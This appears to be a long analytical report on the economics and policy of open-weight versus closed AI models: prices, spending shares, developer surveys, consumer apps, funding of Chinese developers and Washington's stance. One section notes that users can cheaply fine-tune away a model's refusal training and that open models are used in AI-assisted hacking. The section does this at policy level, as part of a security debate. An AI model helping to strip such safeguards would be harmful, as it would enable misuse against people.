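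Open models are therefore much cheaper only at the lower end of the market. Tunguz calculated in July that the median open model near the frontier was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Hosts also compete more on price at the lower end. The Economist found another company selling DeepSeek's V4 Flash for 18 cents per million tokens when DeepSeek charged 28. But shortly after Kimi K3's release, Willison (2026) found that most of its seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same price as Moonshot. Moonshot's licence requires larger hosting companies to reach a separate agreement with it.

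Coding agents show why some customers pay little attention to the price. The agent in the earlier example works for 112 steps, reads about 9.5 million tokens and writes about 95,000. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, with nearly all the input cached, the job costs about $3. If Anthropic discounts cached input as steeply as Moonshot does, the same job costs about $6 with Opus 5.5 and $16 with Fable 5.1. For a programmer paid $100 an hour, Opus is worth the extra cost over Kimi if it saves two minutes of correcting the agent's work, and Fable is if it saves eight.

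### Why tokens and money go to different models

Under the rule, open models do the cheap, frequent jobs and closed models do the expensive, occasional ones. Suppose a company has 9,500 routine jobs and 500 hard ones. By The Economist's figures, DeepSeek's model would do the routine jobs for $380 and Fable would do the hard ones for $1,375. The open model would account for 95% of the jobs but 22% of the spending. If the company used Kimi K3 for the routine jobs instead, they would cost about $9,000, and the open model's share of spending would be 87%. Open models' share of spending therefore depends heavily on which open models do most of the work.

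Trying the open model first gives a similar split. In the example with the 60-cent average, the closed model handles one-sixth of the calls and accounts for two-thirds of the spending.

Spending on routers already looked like this before open-model use surged. According to CodeSOTA (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by spending in April, at about $25 million a month across 24 applications, but only about fourth by tokens. Tunguz (2025) saw the market dividing in OpenRouter's data the previous December, when open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper but closed providers still had pricing power. PitchBook (2026) likewise thinks Anthropic is winning customers on value rather than price.

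Evidence on how individual firms divide their work between models is mostly anecdotal. Sacra says that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open models had surged because flagship models were too expensive.

The best-documented case is the coding tool Cursor. The Information reported that its gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter that ended in January. High computing costs meant that it spent about $1.23 to deliver its service for every dollar it took in. Cursor built its own Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which gives it more control over the cost of each request. A programmer who picks the best tool may therefore be using an open model without knowing it. This complicates Lambert's division of the market, because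 he expects closed models to dominate coding assistants.

### Does the threshold move?

People who expect open models to take over most work assume that today's tasks will stay about as hard as they are now. Invoices, for example, will be no harder to read in 2028. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-level model has fallen by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. On this view, open models will eventually almost never fail at each kind of work, and nobody will have a reason to pay more.

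Lambert argued in Interconnects that people who rely on coding agents "will always pay more for the best rather than settle for good enough". He compares them to iPhone buyers, who could save money on an Android phone but don't want the small annoyances. As models improve, these users give them longer and harder jobs, so their work continues to need frontier models. If models ever became capable enough for everything, he expects closed developers would compete on speed instead. He concedes that many companies are probably pushing agents on employees who benefit little from them, and those employees' work is the easiest to move to cheaper models.

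In a simple model, which side is right depends on how fast AI work grows and how far open models trail. Suppose total AI work grows by a factor G each year, all the growth comes from tasks that closed models have only just become able to do, and open models take over each task L years later. The share of the work that only closed models can do is then 1 − G^(−L). If the work grows ninefold a year and open models trail by six months, that share is 67%. If growth slows to 50% a year with the same lag, the share is 18%. Lambert's users would then dominate during a boom, and cheap models would do most of the work afterward. In practice, much of the growth comes from people doing more easy work, which makes the closed share smaller.

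From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while the average price per token fell by 84%, so spending grew 8.4-fold. If customers had only brought the same work as before, their spending would have fallen with the price. This suggests that the amount of work was not fixed, at least on OpenRouter.

The average price also fell because customers moved to open models, so open and closed models need separate estimates. Open models' share of tokens rose from about 31% to 78% over the year. Closed models' share of spending probably started near 95%, judging by Nagle and Yue's figure for mid-2025, and ended at about 74%. Applying these shares to OpenRouter's growth figures gives the following estimates.

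| | Tokens | Spending | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 17 times as many | 6.5 times as much | 61% lower |
| Open models | 131 times as many | about 44 times as much | about 67% lower |
| All models | 52 times as many | 8.4 times as much | 84% lower |

If the starting share was 90% instead, the open row changes but the closed row hardly does. The switch to open models accounts for nearly half of the fall in the average price, and the rest comes from lower prices within each group.

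Lambert's prediction fits the spending data fairly well, because customers paid closed developers more than six times as much at the end of the period as at the start. It fits the price data less well. The average price of a closed token fell by more than half, so customers did not simply keep paying the same premium for the best models. Some of that fall comes from caching and doesn't mean that the work itself got cheaper. The data also include many new customers, so we can't tell from them whether the old ones moved on to harder tasks.

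Anthropic's figures for its existing customers are better evidence on this point. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much by September 2026. They could have moved to cheaper models in that time, but as a group they clearly didn't. However, they may have bought much more of the same kind of work rather than harder work, and the year may not be typical because coding agents took off during it.

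The most recent data point the other way. Since early October, weekly spending on OpenRouter has not kept up with token growth, and the company thinks its customers may be managing their AI costs more urgently. Ramp's figures for US businesses also showed use shifting away from frontier models between August and September. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but the simple model predicts slower growth in spending before cheap models start to take over the work.

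### Closed developers' margins and research budgets

Closed developers fund research partly with revenue from current models, so the threshold affects how long they can stay ahead. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* puts it at 40% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI in 2025. DeLong cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year.

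A developer with a 70% margin has a lot of room to cut prices, but the cuts are expensive. It spends 30 cents of every dollar on serving the customer and has 70 cents left for research and everything else. If it halves its price, it takes in 50 cents for the same work and has 20 cents left. Customers would have to use 3.5 times as much to bring that back to 70 cents, and the developer would need 3.5 times the computing power to serve them.

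Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how much this pressure was already affecting the company. The company took in $17.0 billion, compared with $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the previous three months. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, it still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%.

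Price competition explains only a small part of that fall. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and contract discounts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters, or 3.5% of the total. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing power, including both training and serving customers, fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Adding back the $600 million would raise the second figure to only $1.78, which recovers about a sixth of the decline. Anthropic blames the shrinking margin mainly on $5 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. For now, a shortage of chips seems to hurt Anthropic more than cheap open models do.

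Competition from other closed developers may also have hurt Anthropic more than open models did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. SemiAnalysis, writing before the results, thought Anthropic had enough pricing power that it could plausibly become the first $6 trillion company.

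But the company has little room for a long slowdown. Sacra estimates that it was earning at a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October. It has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, and $69.8 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September. It had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit.

Usage-based charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Customers who pay by use can move work to another model fairly quickly, and the largest ones have the engineers to do it. The five largest accounts provided about a quarter of revenue. If customers moved a fifth of the usage-based spending to open models and Anthropic's gross margin was 70%, it would lose about 16% of its revenue but save less than 5% in serving costs, and its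 adjusted profit would fall by roughly three-quarters. The loss would be smaller as long as Anthropic is short of computing power, because it could sell the freed capacity to other customers or rent less at short notice.

Open developers have their own costs, which limit how far they can undercut closed developers. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August, the first increase in list prices by an open developer. If others follow, the extra cost of a closed model will shrink, and closed models will be worth paying for on more tasks.

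## Convenience and control

At the upper end of the market, open-weight models no longer save buyers much money. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same list price as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scores about as well on expert office tasks. Premise 2 therefore depends on what else people care about, mainly convenience and control, which mostly favor different kinds of model. Closed models are usually more convenient, meaning they take less work to start using and keep using. Open weights can give users more control over where their data goes and what happens to the model. In late 2026, convenience seems to have the larger effect on what people use, especially among consumers, who rarely know which kind of model they are using.

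### What developers report

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones.

Trying an open model costs little, though, and many trials go no further. Of the developers who used open models, 51% had one in production, meaning in software that real customers rely on, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. That works out to about 40% of all respondents with an open model in production and about 45% with a closed one, so closed models lead in production even though more developers had used open ones.

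Mozilla also published the difficulties developers have with open models. The most common was the cost of computing infrastructure, at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance at 26%, maintenance at 24% and complex deployment at 23%. Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough. People who had given up on open models named cost and compliance about as often as people who still used them, but complained more about operational work.

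The regional figures fit this. Closed models had more users than open ones only in South America and Western Europe, and developers in those two regions were the most likely to complain about deployment (30% and 27%). In East Asia outside China, where 89% of developers used open models, only 11% complained about it. The South American sample was only 147 people. Practice may also make deployment easier, so low adoption could cause the complaints as well as result from them.

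Production rates for open models barely rose with company size, from 53% at the smallest businesses to 57% at the largest, while those for closed models rose from 54% to 73%. This is harder to explain, because running an open model in-house ought to suit large companies best. The staff who look after it cost much the same however heavily the company uses it. An engineer who costs $15,000 a month adds 15% to an AI bill of $100,000 but quadruples one of $5,000.

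SlashData infers that individual companies can't solve the problem by spending more, because otherwise the large ones would have done so. That may read too much into the flat rate of open-model use across company sizes, which comes from a sample of 954 professional developers. If they were split evenly into three size groups, each group's rate for open models would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the survey could have missed a real rise of ten points. The rise for closed models is too large to be chance.

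Large companies may get more from closed suppliers. Mozilla notes that these suppliers include as standard SOC 2 reports (an auditor's examination of a supplier's security controls), support for HIPAA (the US law on health records), and zero data retention (a promise to delete customers' text after processing it). A hospital that runs an open model itself has to produce the equivalent evidence. In larger organisations, more people ask for that evidence before a project can go live.

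### Consumer apps

Consumers come closest to a pure test of premise 2, because price hardly affects their choice. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI said around the start of December that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom over 100 million paid. The other users, about eleven in twelve, use it for free and could also use DeepSeek's app for free. Either app would probably answer most of these users' everyday questions equally well.

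*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's results that Gemini passed a billion monthly users in October. The companies' own counts are generous. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower's estimate that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May, when Google was claiming 900 million. The same estimate gave ChatGPT about 1.1 billion and Claude 245 million.

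The best figures for open-weight developers' apps come from China, where the research firm QuestMobile measures app use. 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) gives QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of the year.

| App | Developer's main models | Users | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Closed | 1.2 billion weekly, December | OpenAI |
| Gemini | Closed | 1 billion monthly, October | Alphabet |
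| Claude | Closed | 245 million monthly, May | Sensor Tower |
| Doubao (China) | Closed | 382 million monthly, mid-2026 | QuestMobile |
| Qwen (China) | Some open, some closed | 167 million monthly, mid-2026 | QuestMobile |
| DeepSeek (China) | Open | 130 million monthly, mid-2026 | QuestMobile |

DeepSeek's users spend about as long in its app as Doubao's users spend in theirs. In September the averages were 136.7 minutes for DeepSeek and 132.5 for Doubao, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). DeepSeek's figure had risen by 9.5% since June, while Doubao's had fallen by 7.8%. Working back to June gives Doubao, with its larger audience, more than three times DeepSeek's total time in the app. Kimi's models are also open, but its users opened the app 26 times a month, compared with 66 for DeepSeek's. Publishing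 weights doesn't seem to attract consumers or put them off.

When consumers do switch, they tend to move between closed products. Fortune, citing Apptopia data, reported that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

Gemini has the advantage of coming with Android phones and Google's other products. The News in Data reports that Meta AI, which appeared inside WhatsApp and Instagram, took 20 months from launch to reach a billion monthly users, Gemini took about 41, and ChatGPT took about 44 to reach a billion weekly users. Default placement isn't the only thing that matters, since ChatGPT has the largest audience and started with no phone or social network behind it. In China, AI built in by phone makers reached 755 million people in June and stand-alone AI apps reached 499 million, according to 杨 (2026)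 in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*. But the stand-alone apps had grown by 85% in a year, compared with 14% for the built-in ones.

A default assistant can run on an open model. When Meta AI reached a billion users in May 2025, it ran on Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. A phone maker or office software company could switch its default to an open model at any time, and most customers wouldn't notice. Consumers' preference for finished products therefore favours closed models only as long as the companies that own those products choose them. A few decisions by these companies could move hundreds of millions of users between open and closed models.

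### Why some users want control

The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it, and a government can force the developer to do so. Fable 5 was withdrawn and then changed in its first month. Washington pulled the model in June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). By 19 June, users had lost access in the Philippines, where Javier (2026), in *Why Claude Fable should have us thinking about AI Sovereignty*, took the episode as a reason to think about national independence in AI. By 2 July the model was back with new guardrails and limited access (Harvey, 2026, *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*). A company that had built on Fable in its first week lost the model for about two weeks and then got a different version.

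It's hard to tell how many customers drew the lesson. Constellation Research reports that the open share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August. But the share had already more than doubled between April and June, and Kimi K3 came out in July, so Fable's withdrawal can explain only part of the rise. A cautious company might also keep its closed model and test an open one as a backup, which would process almost no tokens until it was needed. Usage figures therefore probably understate how much companies value control.

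Researchers have some of the strongest reasons to want a model that stays the same. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that when OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, accuracy on a prime-number recognition test changed by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions used in that test, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Closed products also add hidden instructions and filters, so researchers cannot tell what the model itself contributed. A scientist who downloads weights has a fixed version and can see the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, which a doctor, for example, would want before trusting a diagnosis. Yet the paper also cites surveys in which many researchers use closed models, often in rising numbers. Since researchers often choose closed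 models despite having so much to gain from control, ordinary businesses are unlikely to be stricter.

Control over data matters more commercially. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical workloads. A hospital or ministry in such a country can use a closed model only if the developer runs it within the permitted territory, while any local company can host an open one. Even the best closed suppliers can fall short on data retention. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data-retention issues, which Anthropic discusses in its prospectus, among the causes of the company's slower third quarter. Mowshowitz also lists several other causes, so this suggests that some buyers care about data retention but doesn't show how many.

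Developers in Mozilla's survey ranked cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model. Among buyers, 31% prioritised licensing terms and 26% ownership, which SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero calls a clear shift toward control over raw capability. But those are minorities, and a single survey can't show a shift. Customers' behaviour is better evidence. Fireworks reports that nearly all its traffic runs on customised models, so most of its business depends on being able to alter the weights.

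There are few documented cases of an organisation leaving a closed model purely for control. Cursor moved to an open model largely to limit its costs. Mozilla's own examples, such as East Africa's cassava farmers and the Swiss consortium, involve people who never had a closed product to leave. Another example is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. This case also shows that control doesn't always require openness, because a community that owns a model can keep its recordings private.

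### Hosted open models

A company that rents an open model from a host such as Fireworks or Together avoids most of the operational work that developers complain about, but gives up much of the control it would have if it ran the model itself.

| | Closed model through an API | Open model on a host | Open model on own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | The developer or its cloud partner | The host | Only the company |
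| Who can withdraw the model | The developer | The host, but the customer can move it elsewhere | Nobody |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The host, for example by compressing it | Only the company |
| Fine-tuning | Where the developer offers it | Where the host offers it | Freely, within the licence |
| Who keeps it running | The developer | The host | The company |
| Works without an internet connection | No | No | Yes |

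Constellation Research predicts that companies will adopt open weights faster than they adopt self-hosting. This already seems to be happening, since hosts process trillions of tokens every day. Hosting also weakens SlashData's claim that companies can't close the production gap by spending money, because hosts sell the work that companies find difficult. SlashData's survey took place in May, before most of the growth in hosted open models. If hosting solves the problem, the 12-point gap should be smaller in 2027.

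A customer who uses a host mainly keeps the ability to switch to another one. That matters a lot for a model like DeepSeek's, which many companies offer, and less for Kimi K3, because Moonshot's licence restricts large hosts. It does little for secrecy, since any host sees the text just as a closed developer would. The customer can at least choose a host in its own country, or one that deletes the data.

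Larger companies are also buying the firms that connect developers with users. Stripe, the payments company, bought OpenRouter in August for a reported $7.5 billion, and in September Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the site from which most companies get open weights (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads there, according to Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. A company worried about depending on the site can store its own copy of the weights, as Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to do.

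### Running models on one's own hardware

Full control means running the model oneself, and the main obstacle for individuals is memory. A model with 40 billion parameters needs 20 gigabytes when its weights are compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the best graphics card for gamers, has 32 gigabytes. The remaining 12 hold the text the model is working on, and an agent can soon fill them as its record of the task grows. The largest open models have nearly three trillion parameters, and at the same compression one would need about 1,500 gigabytes, or 47 such cards.

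In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single consumer graphics card costing under $2,500 lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months, according to Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real work might be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI had published no newer measurement by the end of October 2026, and the other evidence is mixed. Tunguz says that laptops trail the frontier by three to four months and phones by 23. The phone figure is based on Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which runs on a phone and equals GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that have long been easy for leading models. Mozilla reported a wider gap. In September, the best model for a single graphics card was 23 points behind the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best open model of any size was three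 points behind. Points don't convert neatly into months, but a one-year delay would require the frontier to have risen 23 points in the past year. The delay for broad ability has probably grown to more than a year, even if it remains shorter on narrow tests.

A home card rarely saves its owner money either. In July, one host charged 18 cents per million tokens for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a model that most people couldn't fit on the card. At that price, $2,500 buys about 14 billion tokens, enough for more than 1,400 runs of the long coding agent described earlier. Local use makes most sense for people who can't send their data out, people with no connection, like the cassava farmers, and very heavy users who would keep the card busy all day.

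### Trust in Chinese developers

Most of the strongest open models come from China, which raises two worries. One is that users' data will end up there. That applies to DeepSeek's app and servers, but a company can avoid it by running the same weights on an American or European host. The other is that the model itself might have biases or hidden faults. Changing hosts doesn't remove these, and access to the weights isn't enough to rule them out because, as the Open Source Initiative points out, users can't fully audit a model without seeing its training data.

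Neither worry has stopped developers from using Chinese models on routers. In August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it. In the survey, 18% of developers in Greater China cited security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models, compared with 20% in Western Europe, 27% in North America and 39% in South Asia, the highest figure. If distrust of China were the main reason for these concerns, the Western figures should be much higher than the Chinese one.

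These numbers underrepresent the people most likely to object to Chinese models. The survey question went only to developers who had already used open models, and the routers have few customers among the banks, ministries and defence contractors that might rule out a Chinese model without testing it. Distrust may well be one reason closed models do better in large companies, but the survey results can't separate its effect from that of the demand for contracts and audits.

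Amazon's Ergo should provide a better test in 2027, because it was much further behind the closed frontier at its release than Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its own. If American companies choose Ergo over stronger Chinese models at a similar price, they will be giving up ability to get an American model, and Ergo's share of their usage will show how many are willing to do that.

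## Whether strong open-weight models will keep being released

Open-weight models go out of date, so the bifurcation argument depends on developers continuing to publish new ones (premise 3). In late 2026, this premise looked safe for another year or so. Investors had just given leading Chinese developers more money than they first asked for, and Washington had decided against a ban. The longer term is less certain because most of the best open models come from about five Chinese companies that share the same risks. Most of these companies depend on investors' money, and Beijing could order all of them to stop releasing open models.

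### Who pays for a free model

People who write open-source software mostly give away their time, but training a large model also takes a lot of hardware and electricity. Artzi (2026) asks who will pay for these in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in March that very few companies have a real financial reason to build open models, and that most do it out of hope or principle.

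Chinese developers publish partly to reach customers who would never send data to a server in China. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, says it runs Chinese models only through approved US providers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Thomson Reuters retrained a Qwen model and runs it on its own machines. Neither arrangement would work with a closed Chinese model. A strong release also helps a company attract investors. Kimi K3 helped Moonshot raise $3.5 billion, well above its target of $1 billion to $2 billion, as ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports.

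The drawback is that Airbnb pays the US host, and Alibaba may get nothing. Alibaba can afford this because it has large cloud and shopping businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have to pay for their next models with investors' money, sales from their own servers and any state help. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, three provinces have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half, and Beijing subsidises access to models because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software.

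The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in November that describes open releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It compares them to the cheap network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers, which Congress later paid to remove. Luong is more cautious and leaves open whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of chips. Artzi thinks outsiders probably can't tell how independent the Chinese companies are. If the committee is right, the state might keep paying for open models that never make a profit, which would make premise 3 more likely to hold. But the supply of those models would then depend on one government's plans.

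Nvidia has the best commercial reason to support open models, because the companies that run them need chips. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models but none is big enough to design its own chips. Chip sales pay for Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia has also put about $800 million into the start-up Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Amazon, which rents out computing power, has a similar motive for publishing Ergo, but it shut its main AI laboratory in July, so Ergo may not get a successor.

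Google and OpenAI publish smaller open models, such as Gemma and GPT-OSS, alongside their closed ones. Lambert quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who explained that Google earned its money from search and gave away Android and Chrome to keep other companies from getting between it and its users. Closed products can pay for small open models in the same way, and this is probably the most secure funding for open models. But neither company has a reason to publish a model that competes with its best paid one. Meta's position is less clear. It built its reputation in open models with Llama, and AsiaOne lists its Muse Glimmer among current American open-weight models, but Lambert doubts that Meta's old reasons for releasing open models hold up when taking part costs billions.

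Start-ups can publish weights and charge for help using them. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Such a company depends on good open models, whoever makes them. Venture investors have to fund any models it develops itself until its customers pay enough to cover the cost.

Public consortia don't need revenue because taxpayers can pay for their models. Mozilla reports that the Swiss consortium trained its model, Apertus, on public supercomputers. The problem is scale, since Apertus had at most 70 billion parameters when it came out in 2025, while the largest open models now have nearly three trillion.

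| Developer | What it gains by publishing | What pays for the next model | What might make it stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Foreign users and investors' attention | Investors, their own sales, some state help | Lack of money, or an order from Beijing |
| Alibaba | Cloud customers | Cloud and shopping businesses | More profit from hosted models, or an order from Beijing |
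| Nvidia | More buyers of chips | Chip sales | Open models no longer adding to chip sales |
| Amazon | Cloud customers | Cloud and retail businesses | Leaving model-building to others |
| Google, OpenAI | Developers who may later pay | Closed products | Lost sales of closed models |
| Reflection AI, Thinking Machines | Customers for tuning and support | Venture investors, including Nvidia | Investors losing patience |
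| Swiss consortium | National control, research | Taxpayers | A budget cut |

### Signs of strain

Some developers already keep some models closed or delay releasing their weights. Alibaba now offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service and releases the weights of weaker ones, much as Google does. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after it launched the model and had no competing hosts in the meantime. Developers could easily retreat from openness without announcing it by extending such delays to several months.

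Licences are another way to earn money from open weights. K3's licence requires larger hosts, which compete directly with Moonshot's own service, to make an agreement with Moonshot that presumably gives it a share of their sales. Meta's Llama licence had a milder condition that applied only to companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Licences can be hard to enforce, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Llama although its terms forbade it. A hosting company that advertises a model is much easier to catch breaking the licence, so a fee for large hosts might work better than a ban on certain uses.

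DeepSeek raised prices on its own servers. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that from 16 August, V4-Flash went from 28 cents per million output tokens to $1.32 at peak hours and half that at other times. V4-Pro went from 87 cents to $3.96 at peak hours, still about a twelfth of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) calls the increase a break from a long price war. A 1,100% rise is twelvefold, but output prices rose less than fivefold, so the figure presumably applies to some kind of input. Agents' tokens are almost all input, so their users' costs may have risen much more than the output prices suggest.

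The price increase doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek was short of money. The company said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably, and Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* links the change to a shortage of computing power. Under an earlier version of the scheme, the peak hours fell within the Chinese working day, when most Americans are asleep. If DeepSeek kept those hours, Americans working office hours pay the lower rate.

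Published weights limit how much DeepSeek can charge. If the host that undercut it in July still sells V4-Flash for 18 cents, DeepSeek now charges about four to seven times as much for the same model. Customers who want the lowest price can switch to another host, which suits DeepSeek while it is short of chips but not once it has enough.

Lambert predicted in Interconnects in mid-2026 that Chinese developers would be the first to have funding trouble, possibly before the end of the year. So far the opposite has happened. In June, Moonshot was seeking its third round in six months, at seven times its earlier valuation, and Z.ai was worth $80 billion (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). By late July, Moonshot had closed its round at a $35 billion valuation and was seeking another at $50 billion before a Hong Kong listing. MiniMax had already listed in Hong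 Kong and raised $619 million.

DeepSeek had the most success raising money. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that new investors took 17.3% of the company at a valuation of $91.7 billion, which implies that they paid nearly $16 billion, about twice what DeepSeek first sought. The investors include Tencent, the battery maker CATL, Meituan, the carmaker Geely and state-owned phone companies. Many of them could use cheap AI in their own products, so they may care less than an ordinary fund would about DeepSeek making a large profit.

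These sums matter because sales may not cover the cost of the next model. If Moonshot's next model cost the $4 billion Lambert imagined, and Moonshot kept 40 cents of every dollar of revenue after serving its customers, the model would have to bring in $10 billion to recover that cost before a better one replaced it. Moonshot's July round would not pay for one such model, while DeepSeek's new money would pay for almost four. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) notes that open-weight AI was losing money even as investors rushed to fund it.

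Lambert's prediction could still come true late. He expects a lack of money to affect the models three to nine months after it begins, so if funding ran out in December 2026, releases would start to get weaker sometime between March and September 2027. Companies that list in Hong Kong will also have to explain to public shareholders why they give away their main product, and those shareholders might push them to close their best models.

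### What published weights allow

Security is the main argument for stopping releases by law. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Özcan and colleagues explain that this takes little money or effort, since users only have to fine-tune the model on new examples. Even well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for another purpose. The developer of a closed model can block an account or fix a fault for everyone at once.

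So far there is evidence of misuse but not of catastrophe. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, and that attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the centre found the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This supports spending more on defence, but it is weaker support for banning releases, because some attackers didn't use open models and the rest already have the models on their machines.

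Stronger models could change that judgement. Anthropic's researchers think it took five months for an open model, GLM-5.3, to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. If a future closed model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and open developers matched it as quickly, defenders would have only five months to prepare. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish weights only after showing that a model's risks are manageable. They also point out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can release a similar one after very little testing.

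### Why Washington declined to restrict open models

Officials in the Trump administration had tried to restrict Chinese models well before the summer of 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which stops US companies from exporting to listed organisations without a licence. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies considered publishing a warning, and the White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who wanted to avoid regulation blocked all four proposals.

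In 2026 a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. But the White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the argument over open-weight models in July. The White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said companies could face sanctions if they went as far as theft. But Kratsios also praised smaller-scale distillation, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) concluded that the government was separating its objection to theft from its view of open models.

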